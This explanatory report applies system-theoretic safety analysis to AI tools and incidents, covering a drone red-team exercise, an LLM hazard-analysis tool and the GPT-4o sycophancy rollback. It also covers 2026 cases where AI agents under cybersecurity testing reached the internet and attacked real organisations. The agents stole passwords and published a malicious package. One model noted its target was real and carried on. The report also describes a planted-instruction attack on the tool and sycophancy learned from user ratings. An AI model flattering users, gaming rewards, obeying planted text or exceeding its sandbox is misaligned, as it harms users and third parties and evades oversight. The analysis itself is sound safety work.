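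The teams in the institute's exercise attacked a design on paper and flew no drones. An outcome of "attack fails" therefore means only that the defence seemed adequate on paper. It could still fail in use, for example because the tags for friendly forces might be unreadable in rain or at a distance. Walsh and colleagues name no outside judge, so the participants apparently decided for themselves which attacks would have worked.

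The percentages also depend on how the red team divided its ideas into separate attacks. Two of the attacks make drones investigate something, one with a single drone and the other with two at once. Counting them as one attack would change every percentage without making the system any safer. The 48% is therefore a share of the red team's proposals, not an estimate of how likely a real attacker would be to succeed.

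The exercise had no comparison group either. A red team without STPA-Sec might have proposed much the same attacks, because anyone planning an attack on a drone would consider its sensors, batteries and radio links. A chatbot has fewer such parts, which may explain some of the contrast with the AI papers. The exercise also can't show whether STPA-Sec helped the blue team, which anticipated 10 of the 21 attacks, because no blue team used a different method.

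A fairer trial would give several teams the same system description, assign half of them STPA-Sec and the other half a conventional method, and have independent judges assess the attacks each team identified without knowing which method it used. Even then, a team's experience with drones might affect the results more than its method.

The exercise did not include a model evaluation, so it cannot show that evaluators missed any of these hazards. It does show that people using STPA-Sec can find a wide range of attacks outside the AI models. Although the blue team had the system's full design and a structured method, it missed a basic hazard and left the patrol gap without a defence. Both teams used versions of the same method, so both could have missed a hazard that the method makes hard to find.

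## AI tools used by safety engineers

Language models helped produce some of the hazard analyses described so far. A model helped list the 1,159 hazards of the hiking-trail chatbot, and an automated form of STPA produced 38 of the requirements for the medical-records agent. Engineers turn to such tools because STPA is slow. For example, *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents free software in which language models complete parts of the analysis.

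*Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and colleagues, 2025) reports weaknesses in analyses by both ChatGPT and Gemini. But a tool can also mislead engineers when its model works well. If engineers design a car's brakes around a report that omits a hazard, the finished car may have that hazard. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, four researchers at Iowa State University built a tool that drafts hazard analyses, applied STPA to it, and linked each resulting constraint to a part of its code.

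### The tool and its five controllers

An engineer gives the tool a short description of a system, such as an automatic emergency brake. A language model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary code then creates four slots for each control action, one for each kind of unsafe control action (UCA). The model must fill every slot or explain why that kind does not apply. Each UCA also gets a slot for a safety constraint.

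The slots prevent the model from skipping a kind of unsafe control action, but it can still fill a slot badly. When Claude Opus 4.8 used the tool to analyse itself, it filled all 156 slots and marked none as inapplicable. This is a little suspicious because some of the tool's control actions, such as overriding a check, are instantaneous and can hardly stop too soon.

The researchers name five controllers in the tool:

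- The model writes the analysis.
- The validators are eight automatic checks that flag errors such as vague wording or an unverified safety standard.
- The voting procedure compares analyses by different models and reports where they disagree.
- The export gate decides whether the tool may produce a PDF or email the report.
- The on-call engineer can override the gate.

The tool also gives the model a "constitution" of 29 written principles. Of these, 21 concern the content of the analysis, such as not inventing standards. The other 8 are constraints from the STPA and govern the system around the model. Six of them address the hazards below. The remaining two require a record of each run's settings and limit how much sensitive text the tool keeps. The classes in the table are not the researchers' own.

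| Hazard | Class | Constraint | What the code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool makes a model call without logging it | Misconfiguration | Record every call | Adds a line to a log |
| Results come from different model versions and nobody notices | Misconfiguration | Record the exact model and version | Saves the model's identifier with each run |
| The constitution changes between runs | Misconfiguration | Record which constitution applied | Saves a fingerprint of its text |
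| Voting reports disagreement between equivalent findings | Interface | Match findings by meaning | Compares words instead of identifiers |
| The tool sends a report with unresolved validation errors | Interface | Export only after validation | Blocks the PDF and the email |
| An altered system description steers the analysis | Tampering | Treat the description as data and check its origin | Handles the description as untrusted input |

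### Settings that change between runs

Suppose an engineer analyses a brake with an AI tool in March, and the report lists the hazard that the brake fails to respond to cyclists at night. In June she changes the design slightly and runs the tool again, and the new report doesn't list that hazard. The design change may have removed it, or it may be missing because the June run used a different model or constitution.

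The researchers reached their models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, and they warn that a provider can change a hosted model without notice. Given the same description, constitution and settings, GPT-4o wrote 48 UCAs and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 248. Updating one model would probably change the results less than switching to another company's model, but even a small change could leave the cyclists out of the analysis.

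A colleague might also edit the constitution without telling anyone. In tests with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the average number of unsafe control actions fell from 143 with no constitution to 97 with the full one. The researchers interpret the drop as better focus. Whether or not they are right, an engineer who compared two such reports without knowing the constitution had changed might attribute the lower count to a safer design.

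The tool therefore saves a record of every run, including the model's identifier, the settings that control randomness, and hashes of the system description and the constitution. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and in practice any edit to the text changes it. If the March and June hashes of the constitution differ, someone has edited it. To learn whether the edit removed the hazard, the engineer would have to run the new design under the old constitution, which she can do only if she has kept a copy.

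The record is less helpful if a provider changes a model but keeps its identifier, because the entries for the old and new versions look the same. The engineer would notice the change only if the same prompt produced a different answer, and some models vary their answers even when they haven't been changed. Over three runs on the same input, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote an average of 253 unsafe control actions (UCAs), with a standard deviation of 17.

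This kind of variation also misled the researchers. In an early run, the model's analysis covered all eight new principles only when the model had the strongest constitution, which looked like evidence that the constitution worked. They report that the effect disappeared when they repeated the experiment with as little randomness as possible.

Missing log entries make it harder to trace how the tool produced a report. For instance, if the tool repeats a failed call without logging the second attempt, nobody can later establish which prompt led to which part of the report. Feedback is missing whether a setting or a programming mistake caused the gap.

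The logging constraint also conflicts with another of the eight. The log is supposed to contain enough to reconstruct the tool's prompts and the model's responses. But the prompts may include confidential design details, so the tool stores only fingerprints by default. Engineers can use a fingerprint to confirm that a saved response is genuine, but not to recover a lost one. They can store the full text if they accept the risk to confidentiality.

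### Errors at the handovers

A report can go out with unresolved errors if the validators and the part that sends the email are not connected properly. Suppose the model writes that the brake must respond "in a timely manner". A validator flags this because nobody can test it. If the email step does not check for flags, the recipient gets what looks like a finished report. The export gate closes this gap with a simple rule:

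export allowed = (number of errors is 0) or (engineer gives a written reason)

The tool saves the reason, so a later reviewer can see who bypassed the gate and why. But the gate blocks only the PDF and the automatic email. The tool always writes a plain-text version for the engineer to correct, and the engineer could attach that version to an ordinary email. The validators also check mostly form, so they would accept "within 200 milliseconds" even if the brake had to respond within 100.

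One of the researchers' own runs may contain another interface hazard. DeepSeek-V3 gave incomplete answers for eight UCA slots, and the tool marked them "N/A" so that the run could finish. The researchers present this as a strength because the tool did not crash and an engineer can find the eight slots in the records. But "N/A" also marks a kind of UCA that the model judged inapplicable, and the tool writes no constraint for slots marked this way. A hurried reader could conclude that the model had ruled out eight dangers that it never analysed.

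The voting hazard came to light because it actually happened. The first version of the tool compared findings by their identifiers, so it reported 100% disagreement when two models gave the same controller different names. An engineer might then waste time on disputes that don't exist or learn to ignore the voting altogether. The current version compares words instead:

similarity = words in both findings / different words in the two findings together

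The tool ignores common words such as "by" and "too", and counts two findings as a match if their similarity is above 0.4. For example, "vehicle brakes too late" and "late braking by car" share only "late" out of five distinct remaining words, so their similarity is 0.2 and the tool reports a disagreement even though they mean the same thing.

This happens often. The researchers checked the procedure against an embedding model, which compares meanings.

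| Kind of finding | Matched by shared words | Matched by embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 26% | 87% |
| Hazards | 20% | 71% |
| Unsafe control actions | 22% | 75% |
| Constraints | 16% | 58% |
| Controllers | 75% | 79% |

The embedding figures are regarded as upper bounds, so the true rates of agreement may be lower. Still, the repair seems to have fixed the problem for controllers but left much of it in place for everything else. The constraint requires the tool to match findings by meaning, but the code does so only roughly.

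### An altered system description

A supplier who wants a component to look safe could add a sentence to the component's description telling the model to leave out sensor failures. The model reads the description and its instructions as one stream of text, so it may follow the added sentence. The eighth constraint requires the tool to treat anything in the description as information and never as an instruction. The tool should also report the added sentence to the engineer and check where the description came from.

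The supplier could achieve the same result without planting an instruction by deleting the statement that the brake has only one radar. The model would then have no planted instruction to resist and no way to detect that the radar has no backup. The saved fingerprint would reveal a deletion made between two runs, but not one made before the first run. Only a comparison with the original design documents would reveal the earlier deletion, so checking the description's origin matters at least as much as the model's resistance to planted instructions.

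### What a test of the model would show

An evaluator who tests the model alone gives it a description and a set of principles, then judges the answer. The answer is the same whether or not the tool logs the call. The evaluator uses a known model version and a fixed constitution, so neither can change unnoticed. The evaluator also reads the answer without involving the gate or the voting procedure. The first five hazards in the table therefore cannot affect the result, however many questions the evaluator asks.

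Tampering is a partial exception because an evaluator can plant instructions in a description and see whether the model follows them, as the researchers did. But the evaluator writes the test descriptions, so the test cannot show whether someone could alter a real description before it reaches the tool.

The planted instructions were part of an experiment with 20 requests, each meant to provoke a particular fault, such as an invented standard or an overconfident verdict. The researchers ran every request three times under five versions of the constitution and scored the 300 answers from 0 (unsafe) to 2 (fully safe). Compared with no constitution, the 21 principles about content raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 and the share of fully safe results from 10% to 80%. A general set of principles that Anthropic had published for its Claude models had almost no effect (average 1.05).

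After the researchers added the eight principles from the STPA, the score fell by 4.3%, which could easily be chance. They had expected no improvement, because a single question and answer never involves the log or the gate. The result fits the view that a model test cannot detect system-level hazards, but it would look the same if the principles were useless.

Testing the whole tool would resolve most of these questions. A programmer could insert an error into a report and see whether the tool emails it, or edit the constitution and see whether the fingerprint changes. The researchers include an automatic test that each constraint points to a real part of the code, but this is a weaker check because that code might not work.

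### Whether the tool discovered its own hazards

The researchers claim that the tool can derive the eight principles by analysing its own design. They gave it a description of itself and searched the resulting analysis for phrases that matched each principle. The analysis covered all eight with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, and three with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They then tried a second, independently written tool that reviews code. Its description did not mention logging, model versions or planted instructions, yet the two Claude models again covered all eight.

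The claim is weaker than it sounds because the prompt in these runs already included the constitution. Several of the eight principles are explicit instructions to list the hazard in question. For example, the one about model versions requires an unsafe control action (UCA) in which the version changes silently between runs. A capable model would produce these hazards by following instructions, without discovering them.

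Runs without a constitution are better evidence that models can identify many of these hazards from the tool's description alone. In those runs, the two GPT models covered an average of 4.7 of the eight principles, more than the 3.0 they covered with the full constitution. Only this weaker pair was tested without the constitution, so the two Claude models' results without it are unknown.

As a control, the researchers analysed an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. With the full constitution, the GPT models covered none of the eight principles for any of these systems, and the researchers conclude that the hazards are specific to AI tools. Other runs in the paper fit this conclusion less well. Claude Sonnet 4 covered an average of 3.7 principles for the infusion pump, and Gemini 2.5 Flash covered 2.0 for the brake. Some of these matches may be legitimate, since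 a pump's software can also need logs and version records. Others may come from the phrase search, which finds more matches in longer texts.

The same team built the tool, analysed it, wrote the principles and devised the tests, and no practising safety engineer has scored the results independently. The researchers acknowledge this and call expert scoring the most important missing check. Logging and version records are ordinary good practice in software, so a competent programmer might have listed several of these hazards without STPA. But the analysis also links each record to a loss, which gives the operator a reason not to switch the record off.

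### The engineer who relies on the tool

*Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (Zafar, Carella and Mata, 2025) applies System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the use of language models in safety-critical engineering. It identifies key risks in the tool's behaviour and in the way engineers interact with the model. All five hazards in the paper's first two classes concern what the tool does, but people can also misuse a tool that works properly. The three researchers work at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Germany and presented the study at a workshop on automotive safety.

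The study stresses that language models are nondeterministic, so the same input can produce different outputs. An engineer who runs an analysis only once may therefore accept a result that a second run would contradict. The study recommends careful human oversight, with validation of the tool's output and training for engineers, but says researchers still need to test whether these measures work in real projects.

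Fraunhofer IKS is developing an assistant for hazard analysis and risk assessment. According to the institute's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification*, a model that is simply asked to list hazards gives answers that are inconsistent in structure and hard to trace back to their inputs. The assistant instead follows a fixed workflow that the engineer leads, so that each result is easier to review.

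Engineers may not review the results properly because the models produce so many. If an engineer needed 3 minutes to check each UCA, the 48 from GPT-4o would take about two and a half hours and the 248 from Claude Sonnet 4 more than twelve. Engineers would therefore have more reason to skim the output of the more thorough model. The Iowa State tool has a mode that lets an engineer review and correct the analysis after every step, but the researchers ran their experiments without an engineer, so they could not measure how many errors one would catch.

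## Two product faults that passed the developers' evaluations

Most of the hazards described so far were found by analysing designs, simulations or invented cases. Two incidents from 2025 help show whether such hazards also occur in products that millions of people use. In April, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, its chatbot, because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In September, Anthropic reported three faults in the systems that run its Claude models. Both companies had tested their products, and each published a postmortem explaining what went wrong and why.

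Neither company's postmortem is a system-theoretic analysis. The control loops and hazard classes below come from an outside reading of the two accounts. There seems to be no published CAST or STPA of the GPT-4o update, though it is less certain that none exists for Anthropic's faults. *M-CARE* (2026) describes the update as a medical case report, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses it as an example of an incident with causes inside the AI system. Both rely on OpenAI's public statements, so neither independently confirms OpenAI's account.

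### How user ratings entered GPT-4o's training

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek a user's approval at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as well as flattering them.

OpenAI makes such updates by testing many small changes separately and then combining them in one model. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the simplest case, the total reward is a weighted sum:

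R = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user ratings

The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI has not published its reward signals or their weights, so this example uses invented numbers to show how changing a weight can reverse what the model learns. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan.

| Answer | Main signal | User ratings | Total if ratings count for 10% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
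|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the weaknesses | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Praises the plan | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

With these scores, training favours praise once the ratings count for more than a third of the total. OpenAI believes something similar happened, because the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update also included newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. If so, this was an interaction hazard, but between training changes rather than components of a running product.

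The ratings have attracted most of the blame. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all and thought this was the first time OpenAI had added a reward of this kind. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, describes user ratings as a normal part of how the company teaches its models, so the new part may have been the separate reward and its weight.

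### Good scores and uneasy testers

Before the release, OpenAI put the update through several kinds of review.

| Review | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the update |
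| A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | How the model comes across in conversation | Some said it "felt" slightly off |

None of the evaluations required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made their work part of the release process.

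The company then had to decide whether to release the update despite the testers' unease, given the good numbers. It released the update because the users in the trial had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a fuller account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions and chosen a handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. In the A/B tests, users preferred the answers from one version, called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking.

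The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a channel on the messaging service Slack to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. In that case, the people making the decision may have received a vaguer warning than the testers could have given.

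It is not publicly known who made the decision. OpenAI writes only that "we" decided. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but do not say that he approved its release. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists the approval process and the person accountable for it among its open questions, and a CAST investigator would need answers to both.

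### Feedback that measured approval

*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) treats the organisation that develops a system as the controller, and the system in its surroundings as what it controls. Here, OpenAI controls ChatGPT by choosing the reward signals and deciding when to release an update. It gets feedback from ratings, usage figures and testers' impressions. The unsafe control action was releasing the update to everyone while the model was encouraging people's harmful ideas.

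In the image-generator and hospital cases, information did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI had plenty of timely information, but it was misleading because it measured whether people liked an answer. A person whose bad business plan earns praise may well press thumbs-up, and that rating stays the same if the plan fails six months later.

The A/B test was a poor check on this problem because it also measured approval. Training had pushed the model towards answers that users rate highly, and users in the test did rate it highly. The hospital algorithm's evaluators made the same kind of mistake when they compared its cost predictions with actual costs. The expert testers were the only reviewers whose judgement did not depend on users' approval, but they had no authority to block a release based on their impressions.

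Feedback exposed the problem much faster after the release. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's written instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began reverting to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Many of the complaints were public, but people who complain online are not a representative sample either. Most users may have liked the new version, as the A/B test indicated, which would make approval an even worse measure of safety.

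Restoring the earlier version only partly fixed the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, a March update called GG, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessor. They also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was in use for only a few days, so these cases are not evidence about it in particular. They do point to a second gap in the feedback, because OpenAI was then looking for fraud and foreign influence operations but not for signs of psychological distress.

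OpenAI announced several changes:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release, even if the evidence is only testers' impressions and the A/B results are good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
- Some updates will go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- The company will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

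OpenAI also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when collecting and using feedback. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

### Three faults in serving Claude

Unlike OpenAI in the GPT-4o case, Anthropic had not changed the models that gave its customers worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem entirely to faults in its infrastructure, the servers and software that turn a customer's request into an answer.

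Anthropic runs Claude on three types of chip and sells access directly and through the cloud services of Amazon and Google. The three faults overlapped in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Models affected | Share of requests affected | Closest hazard class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Interface |
| Wrong characters appeared in answers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published | Misconfiguration |
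| The most likely next word disappeared | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not published | Interaction |

**Wrong servers.** From 5 August, some short requests went by mistake to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming feature, which would let the model read up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work among the servers. This unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers, and the share of requests affected peaked two days later. The change fits STPA's idea of an unsafe control action well, because it caused damage only in a context that the engineers did not know about.

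The effect on customers was larger than the initial 0.8% suggests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of going wrong, someone who sent 50 would have a 33% chance of at least one bad answer:

1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 0.33

The requests were not actually independent, because a follow-up message usually went to the same server as the one before it. A user could therefore get a series of poor answers. The fault was much rarer on the cloud services, with a peak of 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's.

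On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to servers that use Google's TPU chips. The model occasionally produced text that made no sense in context, such as a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer or an obvious syntax error in a program. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. To save time, Anthropic's software first selected the most likely candidates with an approximate method. A bug in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method drop the most likely token.

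To see the effect, suppose that the model gives "Paris" a 95% chance as the next word and "Lyon" 2%, with 3% shared among other words. If "Paris" disappears, the chance of "Lyon" becomes

0.02 / (1 − 0.95) = 40%

In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes vanished, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. Some operations stored the probabilities as 16-bit numbers and others as 32-bit numbers, so the token ranked most likely could differ between them. In late August 2025 the engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which then seemed unnecessary. They did not know that it had also been hiding the compiler bug.

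These faults only partly support the idea that losses occur without a failed part, because the routing logic and the compiler both had bugs of the kind a conventional failure analysis looks for. The bugs also interacted with other changes. The routine change multiplied the misrouted requests, and a correct repair exposed the compiler bug.

### Why the evaluations and the complaints were hard to interpret

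Anthropic's engineers control the service by deploying code and settings. Their feedback came from benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance figures, spot checks, trials on a small group before each full release, and users' complaints. They had no continuous measure of answer quality on the servers customers were using, and no way to link a complaint to the server or change that caused it.

According to Anthropic, the evaluations did not capture the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary by chance. An invented benchmark shows how much noise can hide. Suppose that a model normally answers 80% of 500 questions correctly. The standard error of that score, a measure of its chance variation, is

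√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

If 0.8% of the questions went to the wrong servers and the model got all of them wrong, the expected score would fall by only 0.64 points. At the peak of 16%, it would fall by 12.8 points. An evaluator would notice that drop, but only if they ran the test at that hour and sent the questions through the same routes as customers' requests. A test on a correctly configured server would show no drop.

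Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. The faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to describe random decline. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the routine change made that day. The compiler bug was especially hard to diagnose because the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

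Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the answers they needed to reproduce a fault. An analyst would have to treat this as a conflict between two losses, because the control that protects private conversations also removes feedback about quality.

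The company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the extent of the faults remained uncertain. On 9 September, Anthropic listed two faults as resolved and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped isolate them. Three days later, it added that one of the two had also affected Opus 3. The routing fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September.

Anthropic announced that it would

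- develop evaluations that distinguish more reliably between a working and a broken version of the service
- run quality evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use
- build tools for investigating users' reports without weakening their privacy.

It also added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate method for selecting tokens with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient.

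### Whether a better evaluation would have been enough

One could object that both companies simply ran the wrong tests, and for GPT-4o this is largely convincing. Georgetown Law points to two public sets of test questions for sycophancy, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed such an evaluation in 2022. Nobody needed a hazard analysis to think of testing for sycophancy, because OpenAI's published rules for its models prohibited it.

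OpenAI soon showed that it could measure the problem. In August 2025, its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The real-traffic figures are the stronger evidence because OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. GPT-5's lower score on fixed prompts might therefore partly reflect how well it had learned what the grader rewards.

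A sycophancy test might not have stopped the April release. Adler, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, agrees that OpenAI should have had one but asks what it would have shown. OpenAI's accounts give no sycophancy score for HH, and a comparison with GG might have shown only a modest increase, because GG was sycophantic too. OpenAI was also using its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress, not to block releases. It might have given a bad sycophancy score less weight than the A/B results, as it did with the testers' warnings. The company needed to change how it made release decisions as well as what it tested.

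A new test also covers only the problem that prompted it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. Users could select a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, and the reward used to train it unintentionally favoured metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The metaphors spread to responses without that setting, partly because OpenAI reused the model's text in later training. OpenAI first checked for the problem because users complained and a researcher was curious, not because an evaluation score fell.

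Whether a better evaluation would have caught Anthropic's faults depends on what counts as an evaluation. A more sensitive test of the model alone would not have revealed misrouted requests. The continuous tests that Anthropic promised might have, but they test the running service, including its servers and routing.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes did not affect direct access to the model through Anthropic's API.

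One change was an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had revealed no decline, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. A better evaluation would probably have been enough to catch this fault.

The second change reduced how long the model reasoned by default. Anthropic's tests had correctly shown that answers would be slightly worse and waits much shorter. The company wrongly assumed that users would prefer the shorter waits, and only the users could correct that mistake.

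The third change was meant to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug cleared it at every later turn as well, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Staff did not notice the bug while using the product, partly because an unrelated display change suppressed it in most sessions. A test that left a session idle for over an hour and then continued it might have caught the bug, but someone would have had to think of testing that sequence. Anthropic responded by having more staff use the exact version that customers receive.

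OpenAI had made a similar change the previous autumn, after users complained that its programming agent Codex had become worse. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that neither the team's own use nor its main product figures had immediately shown a problem. The team moved all of OpenAI's staff to the customers' setup and improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that produced the answer. They found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. They also ran evaluations separately on each type of hardware and found that some older machines performed slightly worse.

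They found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. Part of the explanation may be that people were using Codex in more complicated ways, with more tools attached and more frequent summaries of long conversations, which made the model less accurate. Users' complaints can therefore be a reliable sign that something has changed even when nothing in the service has broken, and engineers still have to work out whether the cause is a fault in the service or some other change.

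## Misconfigured tests and late reports in 2026

Users' complaints helped OpenAI and Anthropic discover the product faults of 2025. In several incidents of 2026, AI agents under test broke into the computer systems of outside organisations, and the people affected could not complain because they did not know about it. In some cases, the test was connected to the internet when it should not have been. In an Australian case, the developer reported a break-in about a month after discovering it.

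The control actions and hazard classes below, like those for the product faults, are an outside interpretation, in this case of the companies' accounts and press reports.

### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, reports that in six runs a Claude model had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations.

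All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find hidden information. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for their developers, provided the environment. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet.

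Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and does not say which of them should have closed the connection. It planned its repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributed the incidents to human error and time pressure at Irregular, where staff had not set up the isolation as intended (Bloomberg, *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*).

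The open connection was a misconfiguration, but two companies shared the operator's role. Irregular supplied the machines, and Anthropic supplied the model and the prompt. Anthropic had left off the filters and monitoring it adds to released models, to measure everything the model could do. At least four control actions were unsafe.

| Control action | Controller | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the test machines off from the internet | Irregular | Missing |
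| Allow a test without the usual safeguards | Anthropic | The machines were online |
| Tell the model where it may look | Anthropic | The prompt denied internet access but set no limits |
| Stop the test when the model reaches real systems | Anthropic or Irregular | Missing, because nobody was watching |

The most serious breach also required a coincidence: the name of the target company Irregular had invented matched the address of a real website. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one online and attacked it instead. It obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. This was an interaction hazard, because the name would have been harmless on a closed network and the open connection would have been less dangerous without a real company of the same name.

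In another run, the model published a malicious software package in a public library. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In the remaining run, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

### Why nobody noticed from April to July

The earliest of these incidents was in April. Anthropic says staff could have found the open connection sooner by testing every path to the internet before the evaluations began, watching the logs in real time, or reviewing the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. Each company may have assumed that the other had checked, although neither has said so.

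Occasional spot checks would probably have failed. If a reviewer had read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one of the six would have been

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4%

A much simpler check, trying to open a public website from one of the misconfigured machines, would have revealed the fault at once.

None of the three affected organisations raised the alarm, and the two that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the activity. In the transcripts of all four runs against the company with the matching name, the model wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, but nobody learned of this for months.

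Anthropic acted quickly once it began the review on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and identified the three incidents the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and contacted the organisations.

This search was incomplete because the AI agent Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set of tests with internet access, according to a later assessment by the company. Staff found that set in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It contained a fourth incident, undiscovered since January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic's further analysis found no other case of similar or greater severity.

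### The same fault at Meta, OpenAI and Google

Three other developers had similar incidents in tests run by Irregular.

| Developer | Victims reported | When the developer made it public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations, then a fourth incident | 30 July; fourth incident in September |
| OpenAI | One website | Early August |
| Meta | One company | 5 August |
| Google | Three companies | 18 September |

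The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving its model internet access and said the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites a person familiar with the matter who said it had changed the other company's internal systems.

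Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Gemini was looking for a fictional company with the same name as a real one. Gemini guessed a password for the real company's service. In two other runs, it searched for the name online and found other companies' login details. Google says Gemini stopped each time after identifying the systems as real.

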